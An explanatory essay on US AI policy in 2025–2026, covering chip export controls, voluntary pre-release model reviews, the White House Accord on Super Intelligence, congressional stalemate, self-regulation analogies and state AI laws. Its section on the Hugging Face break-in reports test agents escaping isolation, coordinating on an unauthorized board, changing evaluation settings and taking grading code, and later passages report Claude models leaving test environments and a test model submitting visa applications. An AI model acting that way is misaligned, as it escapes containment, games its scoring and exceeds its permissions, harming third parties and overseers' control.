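People in China's AI industry have also described the chip limits as an obstacle. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. He might have been exaggerating to win help from his government, though he said this before DeepSeek was famous and while it wasn't seeking investors.

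Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably. AIAIAI.FYI reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be between 750,000 and a million chips, about as many as BIS approved. Other Chinese developers rented chips they could not import, which was legal until November. SemiAnalysis now expects these developers to train models in China and run them abroad. Huang told the senators that no company can stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia had developed software to help detect it.

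The controls' effect on Chinese models is much less certain. The American lead has averaged about seven months since 2023, through periods of tight and loose controls, and nobody can observe how China would have done without them. Abiri points out that scarcity also pushed Chinese engineers to make better use of each chip. The evidence indicates that the controls have left China with far fewer chips than it wanted. They may also have kept the American lead from shrinking, but the evidence does not show that they lengthened it.

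### Who should decide on licenses

Biber describes several remedies for an agency that neglects one of its goals, and Americans have proposed or tried some of them for chips. Congress could take back part of the decision. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill on chip exports that the White House opposed (Roll Call, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) explains that the bill would let Congress review chip sales as it reviews arms sales, and ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years. The ban would bind the government more firmly than the review. Congress has had the power to reject arms sales for decades, but by 2025 it had never blocked one with a formal vote of disapproval, partly because the president can veto the disapproval.

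Another of Biber's remedies is to let a second agency, with a different mission, overrule the first. The rule of November 2026 came close to this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce had been slow, but this arrangement quickly produced a restriction. Treasury is not neutral on security either, though, since Bessent has led trade talks with China and the tariff on chips brings in revenue.

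The Defense, State and Energy departments already review license applications and can object to them. When they disagree with BIS, the dispute goes first to a committee that a Commerce official chairs, and they can appeal from there as far as the president. Giving one of these departments the final decision would shift it to people with less interest in sales, though perhaps also less knowledge of the market.

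None of these arrangements would do much to stop a president who wants the sale. When Trump announced the H200 decision, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren protested to Commerce that "the President directing you to approve licenses" undercut national security, according to Meeks's office. They also objected to the approval a month earlier of about $1 billion in chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A more independent licensing office might have given Trump different advice, but only a statute could have stopped him from allowing the H200 sale.

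## Voluntary restraint in US federal policy, 2025 to 2026

In its first fifteen months, the second Trump administration placed its firmest limits on the export of AI chips and very few on what American developers could build. Between May and October 2026, it added several restraints on those developers, all of which depend on the companies' consent. Officials arranged to test unreleased models, set up a review of new models before release, persuaded the leaders of six companies to sign a safety accord, and created a task force to oversee it.

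### Early access to new models

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models, although Trump had set out on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints. Officials changed their minds because of the risk of hacking, after AI models proved able to find security flaws in software with unusual speed and precision. One of these models was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public over safety concerns.

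A model that can break into computers threatens the government's own networks, which helps explain why this danger persuaded an administration that distrusted talk of AI safety. Early access to such a model serves promotion as well as restraint, because the government can also benefit from using it. An agency that gets the model early can look for weaknesses and repair them before anyone else finds them.

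That month, the government's testing center CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in August 2024, under Biden. The State of Brand, a marketing site, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by late May, including some of unreleased models, and that all five major American developers had taken part. The count doesn't show whether any company changed or delayed a model because of the results, and CAISI has no power to make one do so.

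Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models in late May. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes a draft, published by Politico, that would have given the government 90 days to examine a model before its release. Trump postponed the signing because he was concerned that the policy could weaken America's technological lead. PPC Land also cites a consultant who attributes the delay to objections from the industry and from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

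On 2 June, less than two weeks later, Trump signed a weaker version. According to Newsday (2026), it lets the government spend up to a month vetting the most advanced systems for national security risks, but developers can decline to take part. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico as calling the shorter period the AI industry's "latest victory" in its effort to avoid heavier oversight.

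Soon after the postponement, Trump signed an order with much the same structure but a review period of 30 days instead of 90, so the details seem to have mattered a good deal. The State of Brand had concluded before the signing that he objected to oversight itself and not to the details. If none of the review overlapped with a company's own tests, 90 days would use up about 43% of a seven-month lead over China, and 30 days about 14%.

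Biden's reporting rule and Trump's review are hard to rank. Biden required developers by law to hand over information, including safety test results, but not the model. Trump asks for the model, which lets officials run their own tests, but a company can refuse.

Declining the review may carry some risk. After the temporary ban on two Anthropic models that same month, a company that declined would have to consider whether officials might temporarily ban its next release too. That threat could make a voluntary process more effective, but companies cannot easily plan for it when officials improvise their powers.

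### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents that it believed were isolated. The evaluator METR, which investigated in August, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

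The agents also reached OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code. The company called the break-in a "warning shot".

The June order was poorly suited to preventing such an incident. Officials would examine a model in the last weeks before public release, but these agents did their damage during a company's own tests, which can take place long before a government review begins. A 90-day review would have had the same weakness. To reduce this risk, someone has to check how a company contains its models during development.

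Other developers soon disclosed similar problems. Meta reported an incident in August, and by September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. The companies disclosed these incidents themselves, which is a point in favor of voluntary oversight. But nobody outside the companies knows how many other incidents they chose not to disclose.

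After the break-in, Trump said in response that he was weighing tighter controls, but he also warned about falling behind China. In August, officials completed the detailed framework for the reviews he had ordered in June but did not publish it. On 9 September, advocacy groups wrote to him asking him to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praises the administration's efforts but objects to a confidential process for giving the government priority access to frontier models.

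There are good reasons to keep the framework's test questions secret. Publishing them would help developers tune their models to pass and could show attackers what the government worries about most. But officials could disclose which models the framework covers, how long a review takes and what happens when a model does badly without revealing any of the tests. As long as those rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a review is demanding or a formality, and smaller developers complain that they cannot follow rules they have not seen.

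On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state wins, the prospect of damages could restrain other developers without any new AI law.

### What the accord asks of companies

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, 17 days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. The other signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, one of the document's two pages is for signatures.

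The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models. They describe four layers of control:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from entering computer systems in unintended ways |
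| Internal checks | A team inside the company | Check that the controls and monitoring work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of the board of directors | Receive reports from the other three groups and ensure that the company fixes the problems |

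This is an important improvement on the June order because it covers training as well as release, so it applies to accidents like the one at Hugging Face. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The structure resembles risk management at large banks, which have controls in the business, separate staff who check them, auditors, and directors at the top. Government supervisors can also inspect whether a bank's layers work and order changes, but the accord has no equivalent. Reports from the accord's last layer go to company directors, whose main duty is to shareholders.

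Board oversight may still have more legal force than the rest of the accord. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no serious effort to monitor a company's most important risks. Boeing's shareholders did so after the two 737 MAX crashes, arguing among other things that the board had no committee responsible for safety. In 2021 they settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to the company. If a board committee ignored an auditor's warning about a dangerous model, shareholders would have clear evidence for such a lawsuit. But the suit would come after the harm, and it would compensate the company, not the victims.

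The accord has no penalty, enforcer or deadline. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). He said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but gave them no power to give companies orders. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

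The most important criticism comes from Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), he objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. One company could give its auditor a set of documents and two weeks to read them, while another could give evaluators staff badges and lasting access to its unreleased models, as Anthropic has done. Both could say that an independent evaluator had assessed their controls.

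The accord also does not cover every large developer. Amazon and Microsoft joined the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023, but neither signed the accord in 2026. Microsoft did agree to CAISI's tests in May and signed the Paris Call in November, so it seems willing to accept some forms of voluntary restraint.

### A new name and a task force

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order adds no safety duty. The new term may cause confusion, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. Many of them want to delay that kind of AI while welcoming the rest, a distinction that officials will find harder to express if they call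 all AI super intelligence.

Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026) summarizes Trump's terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

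In early October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee the accord and advise on policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and the operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. It has four leaders:

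- **Jay Clayton**, the director of national intelligence, is its chairman. He led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020.
- **Emil Michael**, an undersecretary of defense and a former Uber executive, is a vice chair.
- **Andrew Ferguson** became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and antitrust agency, in 2025.
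- **Scott Kupor** became head of the federal personnel office in 2025. Before that he was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members also agreed to commission a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Members did not discuss new laws or rules.

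Two other projects could matter sooner. Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are to run a working group on the accord.

The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week, the Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", which suggests that at least some officials thought companies had been reporting incidents too slowly. The Force sounds more like a regulator here than the partner Vance described, but it didn't name a punishment. Its members can pressure companies in other ways. The FTC can sue a company that deceives its customers, and the Defense Department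 buys AI from several developers, though it may need their products too much to threaten them.

Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations wants the Force to work on this, the security of open-weight models, and the dialogue with China. Nguyen's concern about open weights points to a gap in the accord, because monitoring a model after release does little once anyone can run a modified copy on their own computer.

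Others want the Force to ask for more information. In late October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials would then learn about work done before a model is ready for CAISI to test, including the automated research that Amodei fears most.

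### What Congress did

Only Congress could turn most of these promises into general legal duties, and by the end of September it had not done so, though a draft bill in the House came close. Two members from different parties released the draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in the week of Trump's June order. It runs to more than 250 pages. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), the draft's main duties for frontier developers are compulsory outside audits, transparency reports, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It would thus make the audit in the accord's third layer a legal requirement.

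*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines companies under common control as affiliates of one another. Such a clause can stop a developer from avoiding its duties by moving a model into a subsidiary.

The Senate's negotiations had more momentum in September but little time left. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had begun to disagree again about how far their draft should go, though it was still the most likely route to a law that year. Within days, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the alarm in both parties. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett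 and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterm elections was almost gone.

The talks had stalled by the morning of the accord. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. The accord can't have caused this earlier deadlock, but it may have made the deadlock easier to accept, because senators who disliked the bill could now point to an alternative.

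Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, then tried to pass a separate AI safety bill. He had argued in a PBS News interview, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), that the country could do more for safety without losing the race to China. A Republican objection blocked his bill, and on 1 October he was promising to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate can pass a bill quickly if every senator agrees. After an objection, the bill can still pass, but its supporters need time for debate and a vote, which was scarce before the election. Two of Warner's less controversial bills, on healthcare cybersecurity and on customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

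### The case for a voluntary system

Congress's record that month helps the administration's case. Trump got signatures in 17 days, while senators who had been negotiating for longer could not agree on a text. A voluntary system is also easier to correct. If auditors find that a control doesn't work, the companies can change it at their next meeting without waiting for Congress to amend a statute. This flexibility matters a lot in a field where the dangers changed so much between 2023 and 2026.

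The accord also places little burden on developers. No company has to wait for a license, so it should barely reduce the American lead. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California interviewed by Rugaber and colleagues, sees the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves some questions open.

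Companies sometimes make real sacrifices without a legal order, as OpenAI did when it halted a model's rollout the day before the accord. This suggests that voluntary restraint has some value. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny at the time, and a system has to work even when nobody is paying much attention.

A simple condition shows when a promise is likely to fail. Let *b* be what a company gains by skipping a precaution that it has promised, *p* the chance that someone finds out, and *F* what the company then loses. Skipping the precaution pays if

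*b* > *p* × *F*

Suppose that a company could release a model three weeks early by skipping a test it had promised to run, that the early release would be worth $300 million, and that there is a 30% chance of anyone finding out. (Both figures are invented.) The company would gain by skipping the test unless it expected to lose more than $1 billion if caught. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million for each violation, so an ordinary fine would barely affect the decision. The prospect of losing customers, a large government contract or the right to release the model could deter the company.

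The accord could raise *p*, because an outside evaluator may notice a skipped test, but it does much less to raise *F*. If the evaluator reports only to the company's board, customers and officials may never learn of the problem, and the company will then lose little. Wheeler's criticism matters most for the auditors, because a company that can choose what they see has some control over both *p* and *F*.

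### What happened to the promises of 2023

The Biden White House tried something similar in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to test their systems with outside experts before release, protect unreleased model weights and publish reports on what their systems could and could not do. Nine more companies joined later.

Critics immediately saw the weaknesses in the companies' promises that the 2026 accord would repeat. Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* welcomed the promises but found them vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timing. The companies had agreed to keep the promises until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and more than three years later no such federal regulations have come into force.

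In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only about 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Those scores probably understate what the companies did. A developer may guard its weights well without disclosing how, and some of the 16 do not build frontier models. But the results are consistent with companies putting most of their effort into promises that outsiders can see them keep. Safety documentation also came late when competition was intense. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying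 that the early version was experimental, although anyone could use it.

The commitments still had some value. Before 2023, few developers regularly published the results of dangerous-capability tests, and several frontier companies now do so for most major models. They might have started anyway, because customers and researchers were asking for the results.

Public promises can also become legally enforceable. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* argued in 2023 that the testing records the companies had promised could help it do so. A company that advertised outside tests but didn't carry them out might be deceiving its customers. But this works only if the FTC chooses to sue, and in 2025 the White House asked for a review of past FTC investigations that might burden AI companies. Ferguson's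 place on the Force could make such cases more likely, or make the FTC more willing to settle matters quietly.

### Self-regulation in finance

Wall Street has had both voluntary supervision and supervision backed by law. In 2004, the SEC created a program to supervise the five largest independent investment banks, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. The banks chose to join and could leave. By late September 2008, Lehman had gone bankrupt, two others had agreed to be bought, and the last two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the program that month, saying the crisis had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work".

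Cox had a motive to blame the program's design, because the SEC's inspector general found that his own staff had noticed warning signs at Bear Stearns and done too little about them. Even so, the design did weaken the supervisors, because a bank that disliked their demands could leave the program. AI companies can likewise stop cooperating with CAISI or the Force.

A second financial model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is more encouraging, and Clayton knows it well from overseeing it at the SEC. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for the firms that trade securities for the public. The industry pays for it, and its examiners understand the business. But the law requires most such firms to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the SEC must approve its rules and can overturn its decisions.

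Even that system has failed at times. In the 1990s, many dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided certain price quotes, which kept their profit on each trade high at their customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor, an industry body, protected its members by doing little about it. After academics pointed out the pattern, it took the SEC, a government agency with authority over the organization, to correct the problem. In 1996, the SEC formally censured the organization and required it to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

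### Self-regulation in nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best example of an industry that improved its own safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every American nuclear plant and gives it a confidential rating. The heads of the utilities learn how their plants compare with the others, and a poor rating can raise insurance costs. Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that companies put up with this because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

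AI developers are in a similar position. After the Hugging Face incident, every large developer had to answer questions about agents for which only OpenAI was responsible. This shared risk gives developers a reason to want their competitors to be careful.

But the comparison is too favorable to self-regulation, for two reasons. In the 1980s, most utilities had regional monopolies, so they could share safety knowledge without losing customers to each other. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and what they know about controlling a model may also help a rival build one. INPO also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, and INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had little effect until the commission showed that it could stop the reactors. INPO had complained of poor management there for years when, in March 1987, the commission shut the plant down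 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a blunt letter to the owner's directors, and the company's top executives soon left.

The historical record therefore supports Wheeler's view on enforcement and the administration's on expertise. Wheeler had already called industry's role insufficient in September, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), but he does not want to exclude companies altogether. When AI executives offered the G7 countries a common framework for setting standards, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept if officials and civil society took part and the standards could be enforced. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

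An AI version of FINRA would not have to slow developers much. Companies could write most of the technical standards and change them quickly, while a government agency approved the standards, chose or certified the auditors, and received their reports. The body could also let competitors discuss common limits with less legal risk. The Force can invite companies to form such a body under its existing authority, and it could publish the August framework whenever Trump allowed. But it cannot make developers join, and those that expect to gain by moving faster than the others are the most likely to stay out. Compulsory membership would require an act of Congress.

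## How mixed aims produce legal uncertainty

Until Congress decides what frontier AI developers must do, they have to guess what the government will require. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration made its reviews of new models voluntary but also temporarily banned two of Anthropic's models. A government that wants both to promote AI leadership and to regulate AI has to choose between those aims case by case, which makes it harder to predict than a government with only one of them.

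A rule's clarity is separate from its strictness. A rule is strict if complying with it takes a lot of effort or if it excludes many products. A rule is unclear if a company cannot tell in advance what it requires, whether it will still apply when the product is ready, or who will enforce it. The September accord is lenient but unclear, since each company can decide what counts as an independent audit. A speed limit outside a school is strict and clear. Companies that complain about AI rules often object to both strictness and lack of clarity, but a government can make a rule clearer without weakening it.

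### Why a company may wait

Uncertainty can delay an investment even when the investment looks profitable on average. Suppose that an AI project costs 100, which the company cannot recover once it has spent it. The project will return 130 if the government settles on light rules and 80 if it settles on strict ones. Each is equally likely, and the company will learn which in a year. If it invests now, it can expect a profit of

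½ × 130 + ½ × 80 − 100 = 5

If it waits, it will go ahead only under light rules, for a profit of 30, and otherwise keep its money. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth

½ × (130 − 100) / 1.1 ≈ 13.6

So the company should wait, even though the project is already worth starting. Strictness alone does not explain the delay. If the government announced a moderate rule today that fixed the return at 105, the average of the two possible returns, the company would have nothing to learn by waiting and would invest immediately.

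Even modest doubt that the rules will be light can delay investment. If *p* is the probability of light rules, investing now is worth 50*p* − 20 and waiting is worth 30*p*/1.1, so investing now is better only when *p* is above 88%. A government that wants companies to build at once therefore has to make them nearly certain that the rules will stay light, or tell them what the stricter rules will be.

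### When a race cancels the delay

The example assumes that the opportunity will still be there in a year, but in a race, a rival may take the market while the company waits. If the chance of that is *q*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 13.6, which is less than 5 when *q* is above about 63%.

Frontier developers may well face odds like that. A year is longer than the average American lead over China and long enough for a competitor to release several models, so developers are likely to invest before they know the rules. Their spending fits this. The largest American technology companies spent well over $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centers, while Washington and the states were fighting over who could regulate AI.

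The race removes the delay, but the company in the example still loses 20 if strict rules arrive. Once it has built the project, strict rules would cut its return by 50, so it has a reason to spend up to 50 to prevent them. This makes it even harder for the government to impose restrictions later.

A hospital, by contrast, can usually wait a year to buy an AI system without losing patients to other hospitals. Unclear rules are therefore likely to slow the use of AI more than the building of frontier models. This is a poor result for a government with both aims, because it slows adoption without restraining the models that pose the most serious dangers.

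### What economists have measured

In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis measured policy uncertainty by counting articles in ten leading American newspapers. An article counted if it contained words about the economy, about uncertainty and about policy, such as "regulation" or "White House". To check the method, they had people read about 12,000 articles and judge whether each discussed uncertainty over policy.

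Uncertainty by this measure rose a good deal between 2005–06 and 2011–12. In their statistical model of the American economy, a surprise increase of that size was followed by falls of about 6% in investment, 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment. These figures don't prove that uncertainty caused the falls, because bad economic news can cause both the uncertainty and the falls. Their comparison of companies is more convincing. When uncertainty rose, investment fell more at companies that depended heavily on government spending than at others in the same economy.

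Two other studies support the theory. Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook (2012) used national elections, whose dates usually don't change because of a recession, and found that companies in many countries invested 4.8% less on average in election years. Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion (2016) found that policy uncertainty reduced investment most where companies could not easily recover their money, as expected from the example above.

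There is less evidence about AI. In an experiment published in 2022, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and colleagues showed information about possible AI regulations to a random selection of more than a thousand American managers. Those managers attached more importance to safety, privacy and discrimination, but were less inclined to adopt AI. They planned to spend more on AI strategy and less on training staff or buying software. The experiment measured intentions and did not compare a clear rule with an unclear one, but it suggests that the mere prospect of rules can affect companies that use AI. The record spending of 2025 is a reason to expect a much smaller effect on frontier developers than the 6% that Baker, Bloom and Davis found.

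### Washington's attempts to stop state laws

Much American AI policy rests on executive orders, which the next president can repeal. Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months. Trump's review of frontier models could end in January 2029, within the lifetime of a data center that a company starts building today.

The conflict between Washington and the states has added to the uncertainty. On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by a single vote. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators first made this moratorium a condition for receiving certain broadband money, then removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The dispute did not follow party lines. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, backed the moratorium, while his state's attorney general was among 40 who opposed it, according to the privacy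 group EPIC.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defense bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) describes a letter in which 36 attorneys general objected. Congress left the provision out of the bill.

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override these laws. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that a National AI Legislative Framework followed in March 2026.

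These methods add uncertainty for companies at first. A state law remains in force until a court blocks it or legislators repeal it, and the task force can win only if it finds a legal ground. One ground listed in the order is that a state law interferes with interstate commerce. That argument became harder to use in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

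By September 2026 Congress still had no agreement, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited Trump's opposition to regulation as one obstacle. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a relatively weak one on electricity costs.

Democrats won those elections and take control of Congress in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees support for heavy-handed rules among the new members, but points out that any bill has to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. He hopes this will produce a modest law addressing the main concerns. It could equally produce no law, since overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers.

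### Colorado's law and the courts

Colorado's AI law created this kind of uncertainty for companies that have to comply. The state passed the law, one of the first broad AI laws in the country, in May 2024. It required developers and users of AI systems for decisions such as hiring, lending and school admissions to take steps to prevent discrimination. Industry objected strongly, and legislators postponed the law's start date.

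On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law was also the only state law that Trump had singled out in his December order. The department argued that it violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it would require companies to prevent unintended differences between racial groups but allow them to discriminate to promote diversity. One of the department's officials tied the case to the contest with China, saying in a Justice Department statement (2026) that "America's success in the AI race will depend on removing barriers".

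An employer who followed the news would have had to change plans repeatedly:

| Date | What an employer in Colorado could expect |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Duties from February 2026 |
| August 2025 | The same duties from 30 June 2026 |
| 9 April 2026 | The same, unless a court blocked them |
| 27 April 2026 | No enforcement for the time being |
| 14 May 2026 | Narrower duties from 1 January 2027 |

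In April the law firm Proskauer was advising employers to prepare as though the law would start on time, while watching for a court decision that might spare them. Employers who took that advice did some unnecessary work that others avoided by ignoring the law until May. After a few episodes like this, companies will reasonably put off complying with the next law too.

The judge suspended enforcement of the law on 27 April at the request of both sides, according to LawFuel, and never decided whether it was constitutional, so the federal government did not defeat the law in court. The lawsuit was not the only cause of the rewrite, which McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* traces to a working group that Polis had convened the previous autumn. The new version passed by 57 votes to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other.

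Colorado's new law gives people notice and other rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. Some doubt remains about the law because the state's attorney general has to write detailed rules before it takes effect, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's case could still delay the law.

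In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on "nudification" tools, which turn pictures of real people into fake nudes. Each violation can cost a company $500,000. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supported xAI in this case too. The judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so neither case has yet settled how far a state may go.

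The Justice Department itself has both aims, as it is now trying to strike down state restraints on AI while enforcing federal ones. In November 2026 it set up a task force that coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and serves as its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### What California and New York require

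California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are clearer. Both concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or escapes its developer's control.

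California requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do when a model reaches a dangerous level, how they protect its weights, and how they manage risks from using it inside the company. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report with their risk assessments. The state protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks and prohibits developers from making misleading statements about those risks.

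| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the financial regulator |
| Maximum fine | $1 million for each violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Neither state sets a minimum level of safety for models. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the state checks whether the developer follows it. Companies can easily see what they have to file, but the laws do very little to restrain a developer whose framework is weak.

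State laws on frontier models are converging. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed an Illinois bill, SB 315, similar to the California and New York laws, according to Axios. Chris Lehane of OpenAI calls the approach "reverse federalism" and argues that if enough big states pass the same law, the country will have a national standard in practice without Congress. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws the year before, so it now seems to prefer known duties to waiting for relief. These duties also suit large companies that already do most of what the laws require.

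Small differences between such laws cost developers little. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will usually meet both California's and New York's deadlines. Developers would face serious difficulty if one state required what another forbade, or if a state demanded a much more expensive kind of test.

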